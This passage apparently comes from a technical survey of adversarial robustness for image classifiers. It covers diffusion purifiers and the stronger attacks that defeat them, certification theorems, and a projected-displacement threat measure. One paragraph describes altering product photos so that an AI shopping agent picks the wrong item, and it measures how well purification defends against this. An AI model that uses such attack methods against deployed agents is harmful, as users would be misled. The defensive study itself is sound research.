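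The training method may still be useful. Xian and colleagues tested it against ordinary ℓ∞ attacks, which can go in any direction, with a budget of 8/255. On a version of CIFAR-100 in which the largest class had a hundred times as many images as the smallest, adding only the manifold penalty raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 25.9% to 27.6% overall, and from 12.1% to 15.8% for the rare classes. The complete method, which also spreads the classes evenly in the feature space, reached 34.6%, although another table in the paper gives 31.5% for the same setting. These gains come from using the manifold to build a better classifier and don't depend on the argument about probability.

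### Purifiers in place of projections

Purifiers are defenses that move an input toward the data manifold before classifying it. Two early examples are Defense-GAN, which searches for the closest image that a generator can produce, and PixelDefend, which changes the input slightly so that a generative model assigns it a higher probability. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner largely defeated PixelDefend and partly defeated Defense-GAN. They showed that many defenses had seemed robust only because attackers couldn't compute useful gradients. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) describes this failure as recurring.

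Most recent purifiers use a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn noise into images by gradually removing the noise. The purifier adds random noise to the input to drown out the attacker's changes, then uses the diffusion model to remove the noise. The best-known version is DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022. Adding more noise removes more of the attack but also erases more of the details that determine the class.

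This process is not the projection in the theorem, although many papers describe it as a projection onto the data manifold. Its result is random and is not guaranteed to be the natural image closest to the input. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), purifiers rarely restore the original image, and diffusion purifiers substantially change even clean images. No one has proved a bound η for them that holds for every input the attacker can reach.

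Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, reject the idea of projection. The diffusion model is also a neural network, so its output depends on what the attacker feeds it. They prove that an attack which follows the gradient through the whole purifier in effect targets the diffusion model and steers it toward images that the classifier mislabels. The proof doesn't determine how far an attacker can steer it with a given budget, which has to be measured by experiment.

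These experiments are difficult because purification takes many steps, and storing them all to compute a gradient uses a lot of memory. The original tests of DiffPure approximated the gradient. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, questioned this approximation and noted that nobody had systematically compared attacks that use the full gradient. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites two re-evaluations in which diffusion purification had a robust accuracy of 46.84% and 45.83%.

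Du and colleagues computed exact gradients by recalculating the intermediate steps instead of storing them. The table compares their results with the original ones, all for ℓ∞ attacks.

| Defense | Data set | Budget | Original accuracy under attack | Re-measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 70.64% | 42.75% |
| DiffPure with ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 4/255 | 40.93% | 22% |
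| DiffPure with WideResNet-50-2 | ImageNet | 4/255 | 44.39% | 34% |
| Energy-based purifier | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 54.90% | 6.08% |

The energy-based purifier uses a network to score how natural an image is, then moves the image toward better scores in 1,500 small, partly random steps. Du and colleagues retrained it with smoother units so they could compute its gradient. The retrained version had an accuracy of 49.80% under the older type of attack, so most of the drop to 6.08% comes from the better attack. The ImageNet figures come from only 100 images and could be off by eight or nine percentage points in either direction. The CIFAR-10 figures come from 510 images.

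A weak attack can make the same defense look much more robust than it is. A common shortcut is to compute the gradient as if the purifier left the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* explains that this works reasonably well for simple filters such as JPEG compression, which change an image only a little, but not for diffusion models. When Du and colleagues used this shortcut against DiffPure on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 86.08%, twice as high as with exact gradients.

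DiffPure did better against ℓ2 attacks, with 77.65% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the exact-gradient attack at a budget of 0.5. Accuracy also depended on the diffusion model's training data. At the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a related purifier had 35.48% accuracy when trained on CIFAR-10 and 37.89% when trained on a mixture of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures. When it was trained on photographs of food, accuracy under attack was only 7.65%, although accuracy on unaltered images was still 82.75%.

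### Counting the failures of a random defense

A diffusion purifier can return a different image each time it runs, so the same altered input may fool the classifier on one run and not on the next. If an altered image causes a mistake in 10% of runs, a single test has a 10% chance of detecting the mistake, while an attacker who can submit the image ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. If the defense purifies the image fifty times and takes a majority vote, the attack will practically never succeed. The measured robust accuracy therefore depends on what counts as a failure.

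*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing each image once understates the risk from repeated submissions. Kassis and colleagues also count an attack as successful if any of several purifications leads to a mistake, and they use corrected gradients. By this measure, the robustness of diffusion purification falls below 17.19%. This is the right measure for a spam filter that lets a sender try repeatedly, but it is too strict for a system that sees each input only once.

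The choice of measure can also make a defense look worse than it is. DiffPure's reported accuracy under an earlier attack, DiffAttack, was 46.88% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Du and colleagues reran that attack and purified each final image fifty times, and accuracy rose to 61.57%. They attribute such differences to counting an attack as successful as soon as the defense fails in one random run. Their own attack lowered accuracy to 42.75% with the same fifty purifications, so the drop from 61.57% is due to the stronger attack.

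A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a randomized defense is robust. In *Keep It Real* (2025), the first attack on a diffusion purifier was no more effective than random noise. A second attack, against a weaker purifier with nine steps, reduced worst-case accuracy to 14.1% after two days on two powerful graphics processors.

Kassis and colleagues recommend majority voting and find that it restores some robustness against attacks with a norm budget. They then defeat it with changes limited by visual similarity instead of a norm, which bring accuracy close to zero. These changes vary smoothly across the image and are hard for the purifier to distinguish from natural variation.

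### Results in favor of purification

Some newer purifiers have held up better in their developers' tests. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) adjusts the image repeatedly instead of running the diffusion model once from start to finish. Each adjustment combines the results of denoising the image at several noise levels. High levels recover the overall structure and suppress the attack, while low levels preserve detail. This is closer to searching for a nearby natural image, although it still doesn't guarantee finding the nearest one.

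On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the best version kept 88.57% accuracy under an attack with approximate gradients, compared with 51.25% for DiffPure and between 65% and 66% for three networks trained on attacked images. Wesego and Rooshenas then attacked 128 images through the complete purification process. A version that uses only the diffusion model dropped from 88.27% to 71.09% accuracy, while a hybrid that also models typical attack patterns kept 87.50%. The hybrid learns these patterns from examples of attacks, so it may be less effective against other kinds of attack.

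They also tried the smooth perturbations of Kassis and colleagues on sets of 64 images. DiffPure's accuracy fell to zero, while the hybrid's was 90.10%. Against ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 0.5, the plain hybrid's accuracy was only about 69%. Adding a term that keeps the results at different noise levels consistent raised it to 88.99%.

These are the best results for a purifier, but they come from its designers, as did the original 70.64% for DiffPure. The drop from 88.27% to 71.09% shows that this defense, too, looks stronger when the attack is incomplete. Independent attacks may still lower all of these figures.

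Purification also works well against attackers who don't know it is there. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* on a shopping agent, a program that looks at a web page with five products and chooses the one the user asked for. The attacker, who had access to the agent's model but didn't know about the purifier, altered the photo of a wrong product by up to 64/255 per color value, enough for people to notice. With a diffusion purifier, the agent chose correctly on 85.0% of 60 attacked pages. Simple measures such as JPEG compression, at settings that reduced accuracy on clean pages no more than the purifier did, achieved at most 40.0%. Very strong JPEG compression reached 68.3%, but reduced accuracy on clean pages by 7.5 percentage points instead of 3.0.

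The same tests show that an imperfect model of natural images can erase details such as text. Diffusion models usually work at a fixed, low resolution. When Lin and colleagues shrank photographs to that resolution before purifying them, the agent's accuracy on questions about text in the photographs fell by 35.7 percentage points. Purifying them in overlapping tiles at full resolution reduced the loss to 4.0 points.

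Some purifiers have certificates, but these come from randomized smoothing. The purifier and the classifier together serve as the base classifier, and Cohen and colleagues' formula gives an ℓ2 radius that covers changes in every direction. The proof doesn't use the data manifold, and it would hold even if the purifier's output looked nothing like a natural image. A better purifier increases the radius only by making the predictions on noisy copies of the input more consistent. Kassis and colleagues object that the certified changes are small and that each input needs thousands of purifications.

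## Can knowledge of the data give guarantees that hold off the data?

An attacker who leaves the data distribution can defeat a certificate that covers only natural inputs. Randomized smoothing covers changes in every direction, but its proof does not use the data. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) first work out what data must look like for any robust classifier to exist, then build a classifier from the structure of the data and certify a region that extends beyond the data.

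### Robust classes take up little space

Pal and colleagues scale the inputs so that all possible inputs form a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. A class is (C, ε, δ)-concentrated if some set S contains at least a share 1 − δ of the class and has a volume of at most

C · e^(−nε).

So nearly all of the class fits into a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

Their first theorem shows that if a classifier has a robust error of at most δ against ℓ2 changes of size ε, at least one class is concentrated with the same ε and δ, where C is the volume of the region the classifier assigns to that class. If there are K equally common classes, all of them are concentrated, with Kδ in place of δ.

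For the proof, pick a class on which the robust error is at most δ, and let A be the region that gets its label. An input of this class is safe only if the whole ball of radius ε around it lies in A. The safe points therefore form a smaller set S, which is A shrunk by ε on every side, and S contains at least 1 − δ of the class. (The proof assumes that the data stay at least ε away from the edge of the unit ball.) The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a standard result on volumes, now limits the size of S. Adding a ball of radius ε to S gives a set that still fits inside A, so

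vol(A)^(1/n) ≥ vol(S)^(1/n) + ε · vol(unit ball)^(1/n).

A lies inside the unit ball, so the inequality still holds if we replace the last volume with vol(A). This gives vol(S) ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ vol(A), which is at most e^(−nε) vol(A). For ε = 0.1, the safe points make up at most 81% of A in two dimensions, 0.003% in 100 dimensions and less than one part in 10¹⁴⁰ in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10.

The condition is weaker than it looks from these numbers, because almost any shape in high dimensions loses nearly all its volume when it shrinks a little. Suppose the data fill a ball of radius 0.9 evenly, with one class in the left half and the other in the right half. Each class has 0.9ⁿ times the volume of half the unit ball, so both meet the condition for ε = 0.1. But in 3,072 dimensions, nearly every input is within 0.1 of the boundary between the classes, so an attacker can make the two classes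 overlap almost completely, and no classifier does much better than guessing.

### Separation does the work

Concentration alone isn't enough, since two classes might be concentrated on the same set. Pal and colleagues therefore define strong concentration, which also requires the classes to be separated. Each class k has a set S_k that contains at least a share 1 − δ of the class, and at most a share γ of class k lies within 2ε of the other classes' sets. They prove in their second theorem that some classifier then has a robust error of at most δ + γ.

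The classifier assigns label k to every point within ε of S_k, except where two such regions overlap. If an input in S_k is more than 2ε from the other sets, moving it by at most ε leaves it within ε of S_k and more than ε from the others, so the classifier still labels it k.

This proof never uses the volume of the sets. If the classes are far enough apart, a robust classifier exists, and the small volume then follows from the first theorem.

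For two classes, the transport calculation of Bhagoji and colleagues is more precise than strong concentration. In the earlier example, class A is at 0 and 3, class B is at 1 and 6, and the budget is 0.6. Strong concentration, with the best choice of sets, proves that some classifier errs on at most half of the inputs, while the transport calculation gives the exact minimum, a quarter. Strong concentration, however, handles any number of classes with the same short argument.

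A better proof can't replace the distance 2ε with ε, at least for attacks anywhere in a ball, because an attacker can move inputs of two classes to the same point halfway between them. Pal and colleagues suspect that such a proof is possible.

### Escaping the impossibility results

Earlier work, which relied on concentration of measure, seemed to show that adversarial examples are unavoidable in high dimensions. Despite the similar name, concentration of measure is nearly the opposite of the property that Pal and colleagues define. For example, on a high-dimensional sphere, almost the entire surface is close to any set that covers half of it. The survey *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) reports that data that is highly concentrated in this older sense can't be classified robustly.

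To avoid confusion with concentration of measure, Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024), in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, renamed their property localization. They illustrate the difference with data spread evenly over an n-dimensional cube of side a. Halving a divides the volume by 2ⁿ, so the data become far more localized. But the number of coordinates an attacker must change to get from a typical point to a set containing half the data stays the same, and so does the concentration of measure.

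In 2018, Shafahi and colleagues used concentration of measure to prove a limit for every classifier on a sphere. If a classifier assigns less than half of the sphere to some class, most of the sphere is close to a point with another label. A randomly chosen input of that class is therefore either misclassified or open to an attack of size ε with a probability of at least

1 − αβ e^(−(n−1)ε²/2),

where α is the highest density of the class anywhere on the sphere and β depends only on n. Distances are angles, measured along the surface. For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, the exponential is about 0.0000002, so if a class is spread fairly evenly, almost all of it is vulnerable.

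Pal and colleagues construct an example in which α is infinite. Class 1 occupies a small cap around a point P, and its density rises toward P so steeply that the angle from P is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.1. Class 2 is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The bound still holds, but it rules out nothing because α is infinite.

In the example, a classifier that cuts off the cap with a flat boundary is somewhat robust. An attacker with a budget of 0.05 can move half of class 1 across the boundary, but hardly any of class 2, because in high dimensions nearly all of the sphere's surface is close to the equator, far from P. With a budget of 0.1, the attacker can move all of class 1 across. The example allows much more robustness than this classifier shows. In 100 dimensions, if the boundary is farther from P, at an angle of 0.8, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can move no input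 of class 1 and only about 0.3% of class 2 across it.

### How far apart real classes are

For real images, the first thing to check is the separation between classes. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports that in four image data sets, images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, with r much larger than the usual attack budgets. Any such data set has a classifier that is accurate and robust out to r. For two classes, let

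F(x) = ½(distance from x to class B − distance from x to class A).

Neither distance can change by more than the distance x moves, so F is 1-Lipschitz. At an input of class A, the second distance is zero and the first is at least 2r, so F is at least r, and the usual margin argument certifies radius r. If the distances are measured to a sample of the data, however, the classifier is a nearest-neighbor rule, which may mislabel new photographs.

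Real data also contain exceptions. According to *OCCAM* (2024), the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, are typically well separated in both pixels and a network's features, but 40,000 of the images included four duplicates with different labels. Strong concentration can still hold, because leaving a few inputs out of the sets S_k raises δ only slightly. Pal and colleagues did this on the CIFAR-10 test set, keeping the images farthest from their nearest neighbors and recording how the separation grew as they kept fewer. Each result proves that a robust classifier exists for the images they kept, but they acknowledge that this may not carry over to the distribution the images came from.

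Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, consider strong concentration generally impossible to check for real images. Instead, for each class in three data sets, they computed the volume of a box around its images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary most. For photographs of vegetable seeds, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the typical side of the box fell from 0.45 at a resolution of 32 × 32 to 0.05 at 96 × 96. A box around images of all 15 kinds of seed also shrank, to a typical side of 0.10. Much of the shrinkage therefore comes from something all the images share, probably that neighboring pixels become more alike as the resolution rises.

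The boxes may also be too small. The calculation needs more images in each class than an image has color values, and an image of 96 × 96 pixels has 27,648. The seed data have only 300 photographs per class, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made about 100 altered versions of each by flipping, rotating, cropping and similar edits. The resulting box describes those 300 photographs and their edits better than it describes all possible photographs of the seed.

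With volumes this small, the image version of the 2018 bound gives a negative probability, so it rules out nothing. Attacks nevertheless became easier at higher resolutions. For one network trained on attacked seed images, a mean squared change of 0.00067 per color value was enough to fool it on 90% of the images at 64 × 64, compared with 0.000022 at 400 × 400. The total ℓ2 change was similar, at about 2.9 and 3.2, but at the higher resolution it was much fainter because it was spread over 39 times as many values.

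Real data don't seem to rule out robust classifiers, but ordinary training doesn't find them. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimate that the natural images in a CIFAR-10 class vary in 10 to 20 dimensions, while the inputs that a standard network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions. They collected these inputs by starting from random noise and adjusting it until the network was confident, so the 3,060 figure partly reflects the noise. Across 18 networks, those whose confidently classified inputs varied in fewer dimensions had higher robust accuracy.

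Even when a robust classifier exists, it may be impossible to learn. A theorem in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) shows that for any training set size, there is a family of distributions that each have a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. For these distributions, a learning algorithm can always find a linear classifier that labels all unaltered inputs correctly, but the classifier that any algorithm learns has robust accuracy below 51% on average. The sign of the last coordinate gives the label in every distribution, but an attacker can flip that sign. The other coordinates also determine the label, but the rule differs between distributions, and there are too many possible rules to find the right one from the sample.

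### A classifier built from subspaces

To get a classifier they can construct, Pal and colleagues assume a much simpler structure, in which each class lies near its own low-dimensional linear subspace, such as a line or a plane through the origin. Photographs of one face under changing light roughly fit this assumption, because adding two photographs taken under different lamps gives the face lit by both.

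To classify an input x, one tries to rebuild it from a few training images s₁, …, s_M. The method looks for coefficients c₁, …, c_M that minimize

Σ|cᵢ| + (λ/2) · ‖x − Σcᵢsᵢ‖².

The first term favors using few training images, and λ sets how heavily to penalize the part of x that the combination leaves unexplained. If x is near the subspace of its class, the method should mostly pick images of that class.

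The certificate comes from the dual of this problem, which is to find the vector d that maximizes

x · d − ‖d‖²/(2λ), with |sᵢ · d| ≤ 1 for every training image.

The constraints describe a polytope K, a shape with flat sides, and the solution is the point of K closest to λx. A training image is active if its constraint holds with equality at that point, so the solution lies on the side of K defined by that constraint. Every training image with a nonzero coefficient is active. The classifier returns the most common label among the active images.

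This classifier uses a nearest point, as does the repaired classifier of Fawzi and colleagues. But here K is convex, so the nearest point is unique and a standard solver can find it to any desired precision.

Let F be the face of K that contains the solution, and let V be the set of all sums of the active vectors with non-negative weights, where an image whose product with d is −1 enters with its sign reversed. Pal and colleagues prove that an altered input x′ has the same active images as x whenever λx′ is the sum of a point in F and a vector in V. The vectors in V point straight out of the face, and moving in such a direction doesn't change which point of K is nearest. Since the active images stay the same, so does the vote. The certificate covers everything in the polyhedron F + V, whether or not it resembles the data.

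### The certified region in two dimensions

Suppose there are two training points, (1, 0) from class A and (0, 1) from class B, so the subspaces are the horizontal and vertical axes. The constraints are |d₁| ≤ 1 and |d₂| ≤ 1, which makes K a square. Let λ = 2.

For the input (1, 0), λx is (2, 0), and the nearest point of the square is (1, 0), the midpoint of its right side. Only the training point of class A is active there, so the classifier predicts "A". Every point to the right of that side whose second coordinate is between −1 and 1 also has its nearest point on that side. Dividing the coordinates of these points by λ gives the certified region, all inputs whose first coordinate is at least 0.5 and whose second is between −0.5 and 0.5.

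This region is a strip that begins 0.5 to the left of the input and extends infinitely to the right. An attacker can move the input from (1, 0) to (100, 0.4), which is off both axes, and the label provably stays the same. The certificate doesn't cover (1, 0.6), although it is much closer to the input. The largest ball around the input that fits in the strip has a radius of 0.5.

The coefficients show why the strip has this width. For non-negative inputs and λ = 2, each coefficient is the input's coordinate minus 0.5, or zero if the coordinate is below 0.5. At (1, 0.3) the coefficients are 0.5 and 0, so the classifier treats the height of 0.3 as an error rather than evidence for class B. With a higher λ, the classifier tolerates less error, so the strip is half as wide at λ = 4.

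A certified region without limits can also be too large. The input (0.8, 0.6) leads to the corner of the square, where both training points are active and the vote is tied. If ties go to A, the certificate guarantees the answer "A" for every input with both coordinates above 0.5, including (0.6, 100), which points almost exactly toward class B. The same can happen with images if the active set for a handwritten 9 includes a few 4s. The attacker can then add any multiple of those 4s without changing the vote, so the theorem can guarantee that a bright 4 with a faint 9 behind it counts as a 9. Limits on pixel values exclude the most extreme cases.

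### Comparison with smoothing

Pal and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with 10,000 training images, each scaled to an ℓ2 norm of 1, and λ = 2. The vote classified about 97% of test images correctly. Randomized smoothing's certified accuracy fell below 10%, the level of random guessing, at a radius of about 0.06.

The polyhedral certificate has no comparable radius, because its region may extend without limit in some directions and end close to the input in others. Usually neither the polyhedron nor the smoothing ball contains the other. One could compare the smoothing radius with that of the largest ball inside the polyhedron, but the exact formula needs a constraint for every corner of the face F, which is impractical for images.

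Pal and colleagues therefore attacked the smoothed classifier with changes that stayed inside the polyhedron around each image. Its accuracy fell below chance at a distance of about 0.4, while their own classifier kept its predictions, as the theorem guarantees. This shows that the polyhedra contain changes that smoothing can't withstand, but not that the new classifier is more robust overall, because the attacker never left the region where that classifier is provably safe. When Pal and colleagues removed this restriction and attacked their own classifier, they fooled it too.

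The smoothing baseline was also weak. An ordinary MNIST image has a norm of about 9, so a radius of 0.06 here corresponds to only about 0.5 on the usual scale. Pal and colleagues report using 100 noisy copies per image to estimate the vote. Even if all the copies agree, the certified radius can't exceed 1.5σ at the chosen confidence of 99.9%. Using 100,000 copies would raise that limit to 3.8σ. They also state that they tuned neither method for performance.

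They also combined the two methods by using the subspace classifier as the base classifier for smoothing. This gives an ordinary ℓ2 certificate, and they present the combination as having the advantages of both. But the polyhedral theorem applies to the original classifier, not the smoothed one. Near the edge of a polyhedron, many noisy copies fall outside it, so the smoothed vote may differ from the original prediction. The proof for the combined classifier therefore covers the ball, but not automatically the union of the ball and the polyhedron. The combined method is also slow, because certifying one image with the subspace classifier took 11.7 seconds on a single processor. At that speed, a vote over 100 noisy copies would take about 20 minutes.

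### When the data do not fit

The method assumes that the training images are clean, lie exactly on the subspaces, and are numerous enough to represent every point of each subspace. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that real training images may be noisy and that real data may not lie near linear subspaces. They hope to extend the method to noisy training data and curved manifolds.

The certificate doesn't depend on these assumptions. The theorem is about the polytope K, which any list of training images defines, so the label provably stays the same even if the images are pure noise. If the data don't fit the model, the vote is wrong more often and the polyhedra may be narrow in directions that matter. In contrast, a certificate for a latent line loses its meaning if the generator is a bad model of the images.

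A low estimated dimension doesn't show that images lie near linear subspaces. Salvatore and colleagues use two estimates, one of which is the participation ratio, a measure of how evenly the variance is spread over directions. If one direction has a variance of 10 and a hundred others have 0.1 each, the ratio is about 4, although the data vary in 101 directions and half of the variance lies outside the main direction. A curved manifold, such as the one formed by portraits of a turning head, can also have few dimensions without fitting into a low-dimensional subspace.

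For CIFAR-10, Pal and colleagues replaced the pixels with features computed from each image. Robust accuracy was higher on features from a subspace clustering method, which are closer to a union of subspaces, than on features designed to match human judgments of similarity. The certificates then cover changes to the features, and Pal and colleagues leave open whether a tiny change to the pixels can move the features a long way. A guarantee for images would require a proven limit on how fast the features change with the pixels, such as a Lipschitz constant.

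### Changes to a few pixels

The 2024 paper by Pal and colleagues applies the same approach to attackers who may change a limited number of pixels by any amount. It again proves that strong localization is sufficient for a robust classifier and that some localization is necessary. If a classifier withstands changes to ε of n pixels, at least one class fits almost entirely into a set of volume C · e^(−ε²/n), where C is at least 1 and the cube of all images has volume 1. For 13 of MNIST's 784 pixels, the exponential is 0.81, so this condition excludes very little. It becomes restrictive only when ε is well above √n, which is 28 pixels here. Delgosha and colleagues found that the attacker's advantage also changes at the scale of √n.

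Box-NN, the classifier based on this theory, stores labeled boxes. Each box gives every pixel a range of values, and the distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels outside their range. The classifier returns the label of the nearest box. Changing one pixel changes each distance by at most 1, so the prediction stays the same if the attacker changes fewer pixels than half the difference between the distance to the nearest box and the distance to the nearest box with another label. If these distances are 4 and 30, the difference is 26, and the attacker can change any 12 pixels without changing the prediction.

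On MNIST, Box-NN had a median certified radius of 13 pixels, meaning that it correctly classified and certified at least half of the test images at that radius. The four earlier results ranged from 8 to 12. On Fashion-MNIST, Box-NN reached 22 pixels, compared with 16 for the one earlier method tested. At small radii, some earlier methods certified more images than Box-NN. Most earlier methods hide or select random groups of pixels and take a vote, which requires many evaluations and gives a certificate that holds only with high probability. Box-NN gives an exact certificate without sampling.

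These certificates cover any change an attacker makes within the permitted number of pixels, including stray white dots that no natural image would contain. The data determine where the boxes are but don't limit the attacker. Learning good boxes is the difficult part. Pal and colleagues start with boxes around randomly chosen training images and adjust them by gradient descent, which works on these two data sets but becomes harder on more complex ones. They attribute this difficulty to the requirement that the sides of each box line up with the pixel axes. That requirement also reduces the distance to a box to a simple count.

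## Can training data separate harmless perturbations from label-changing ones?

A transport path lets the attacker move an input only toward another class. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the differences between classes to limit movement toward other classes, and its threat model allows large changes in other directions.

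A perturbation is safe if the input keeps its true label and unsafe if the true label changes. The conference version of the paper, *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025), illustrates the problem with a photograph of a rose hip and four altered copies. In each copy, the largest change to any color value is 240 out of 255 steps, so an ℓ∞ ball around the original that contains one copy contains them all. Noise, motion blur and a change in saturation leave the fruit recognizable, but the fourth change turns the photograph into a picture of another class. The new measure, projected displacement, is 3.16 for the unsafe change and between 0.38 and 1.30 for the safe ones.

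### Unsafe directions

A direction is unsafe at x if an input that moves far enough along it reaches another true class. Let u be such a direction, written as a vector of length 1, and let g(x, u) be the distance at which the input first leaves its own class. The exact threat of a perturbation δ is

d(x, δ) = the largest value of max(δ · u, 0) / g(x, u) over all unsafe directions u.

The product δ · u is how far δ moves the input in direction u, so each ratio is the fraction of the distance to the class boundary that δ covers in that direction. Movement away from the boundary counts as zero. The threat model at level ε consists of all perturbations with a threat of at most ε. Unlike a norm, the threat can differ between δ and −δ, and the same δ can have different threats at different inputs.

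Muthukumar and colleagues prove that the true labeling is robust up to level 1. If δ takes x into another class, then the direction of δ is unsafe and δ is longer than the distance to the boundary in that direction, so its threat is greater than 1. A perturbation with a threat of at most 1 therefore never changes the true label. A classifier that labels x correctly but changes its answer within level 1 must be wrong about the altered input. Perfect accuracy is thus compatible with robustness at level 1, whereas robustness within a norm ball of radius 1 around the 50.4-millimeter bolt required a mistake.

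The theorem would hold for any threat model that excludes all unsafe perturbations, even one that allows no change at all. To see which safe perturbations the exact threat allows, take a flat boundary at distance m from x. A direction at an angle θ to the shortest route reaches the boundary after a distance of m/cos θ. The ratio is largest for the direction halfway between δ and the shortest route, which gives

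d(x, δ) = (‖δ‖ + a) / 2m,

where a is the distance that δ moves the input toward the boundary, with a minus sign if δ moves it away.

For the bolt, the boundary is at 50 millimeters, so m = 0.4. Shortening the bolt by 0.8 changes its true label and has a threat of 2. Turning up the lamp by 50 units is harmless but has a threat of 62.5. The harmless change has a high threat because a direction that combines shortening with brightening also reaches the boundary and is therefore unsafe, and a change in brightness is partly aligned with that direction. At level 1, the exact threat allows the brightness to change by only 0.8, hardly more than the ball allows.

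### Representatives of each class

Nobody knows the true class boundaries of photographs, so the practical version replaces them with training images. Muthukumar and colleagues choose k representatives of each class. For an input x, every representative z of another class supplies one unsafe direction, from x toward z. A fixed fraction β of the distance to z replaces the unknown distance to the boundary. The threat becomes the largest value of

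max(δ · (z − x), 0) / (β‖z − x‖²)

over all representatives z of other classes.

The defaults are k = 50 and β = ½. With β = 1, moving x all the way to a representative of another class could have a threat of only 1, so level 1 could include pictures almost identical to an image of that class. With β = ½, an input at level 1 can go at most half the distance toward any such representative, so level 1 consists of exactly the points that are at least as close to x as to any of them. Using this heuristic means assuming that the true label changes halfway between two images, measured by pixel distance.

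The method chooses representatives by starting with a random training image of the class and repeatedly adding the image least similar to those already chosen. Muthukumar and colleagues recommend making k, the number of representatives per class, large enough that turning any training image into one of another class has a threat above 1. On ImageNet this took 20 per class, and their computing resources allowed up to 50. With 50 representatives for each of the thousand classes, each photograph has 49,950 unsafe directions, and the stored representatives contain about 7.5 billion numbers.

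The practical threat reveals a weakness that is missed when attacks are restricted to natural inputs. In the earlier example with data on a segment, let (−1, 0) be the representative of the other class. At the input (1, 0), with β = ½, a perturbation's threat is the distance it moves the input to the left. Moving the input straight down by 0.0102 has zero threat but fools the classifier that uses the sign of x₁ + 99x₂, so this classifier fails at every threat level.

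The choice of representatives can matter a great deal. Suppose the only representative of the short bolts has a length of 48.4 millimeters and a brightness of 120, the same brightness as the input. Turning up the lamp by 50 correctly has a threat of zero. Shortening the bolt by 0.8 millimeters has a threat of 0.8, so level 1 wrongly allows it, because the bolt crosses the true boundary at 50 millimeters but not the halfway point at 49.4.

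Now suppose the representative is a short bolt of 49.0 millimeters, photographed at a brightness of 170. Turning up the lamp by 50 makes the input look much more like this photograph but has a threat of 2.0, while shortening the bolt by 0.8 has a threat of about 0.001. The measure now wrongly ranks the lamp change as the greater threat. Using both representatives doesn't correct the order, because each change is then assigned the larger of its two threats, which is 2.0 for the lamp and 0.8 for the shortening. Adding more representatives can raise threats but never lower them, which excludes more unsafe changes but also more safe ones.

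### Corruptions of ImageNet photographs

Muthukumar and colleagues tested the measure on real images using 30 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, compression, fog and spatter, at five strengths each. They applied each of the 150 corruptions to 5,000 random ImageNet validation images and averaged the threat. They treated all these changes as safe. They used the difference between two validation images of different classes as an unsafe change.

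They compared projected displacement with the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms and with DreamSim, a learned distance tuned on human judgments of which images look alike. The table shows some of the values for one photograph of a lionfish, with each corruption at its highest strength. The three scales differ, so values can be compared only within a column.

| Change to the photograph | ℓ∞ | Projected displacement | DreamSim |
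|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced by an image of another class | 0.90 | 3.30 | 0.64 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Defocus blur | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| JPEG compression | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Brightness | 0.47 | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| Fog | 0.61 | 1.87 | 0.49 |
| Snow | 0.82 | 2.53 | 0.53 |

The ℓ∞ norm hardly distinguishes noise from a different picture. With either projected displacement or DreamSim, a threshold can exclude the unsafe changes and include most of the corruptions, on average over the 5,000 images. For projected displacement, Muthukumar and colleagues used a threshold of 1, about half the average threat of an unsafe change. Projected displacement is easier to use for data that people can't compare by eye, because it needs only labeled training data, while DreamSim needs large pretrained networks and human judgments.

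Weather corruptions and strong changes in brightness and contrast exceed the threshold. Muthukumar and colleagues explain that severe weather and digital corruptions tend to remove most of the information in the image. This explanation is less convincing for brightness, which has a low DreamSim value for the lionfish. The bolt example offers a simpler explanation, which is that adding the same amount to every color value moves a photograph toward every representative that is brighter overall, whatever it shows.

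The test is also easier than certification. Its unsafe changes replace the whole photograph, including the background, whereas an edit that turns one breed of dog into a similar one may change far fewer pixels. A certificate must also hold for each input, and averages can hide exceptions such as the rose hip, where one safe change had a threat of 1.30. Muthukumar and colleagues chose k = 50 partly because it separated safe from unsafe changes on validation data, so the comparison isn't fully independent of that choice.

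They also propose two refinements. The first automatically outlines the main object and ignores everything outside it. In one picture, this lowered the threat of a change to the background from 1.4 to zero and raised the threat of a change to the object from 0.68 to 1.78. The second assigns a higher threat to changes toward similar classes. At a given threat level, the attacker can then move an image of an English foxhound less far toward an Irish wolfhound than toward a fire truck, so a classifier loses less accuracy for confusing the two breeds.

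### Attacks on existing networks

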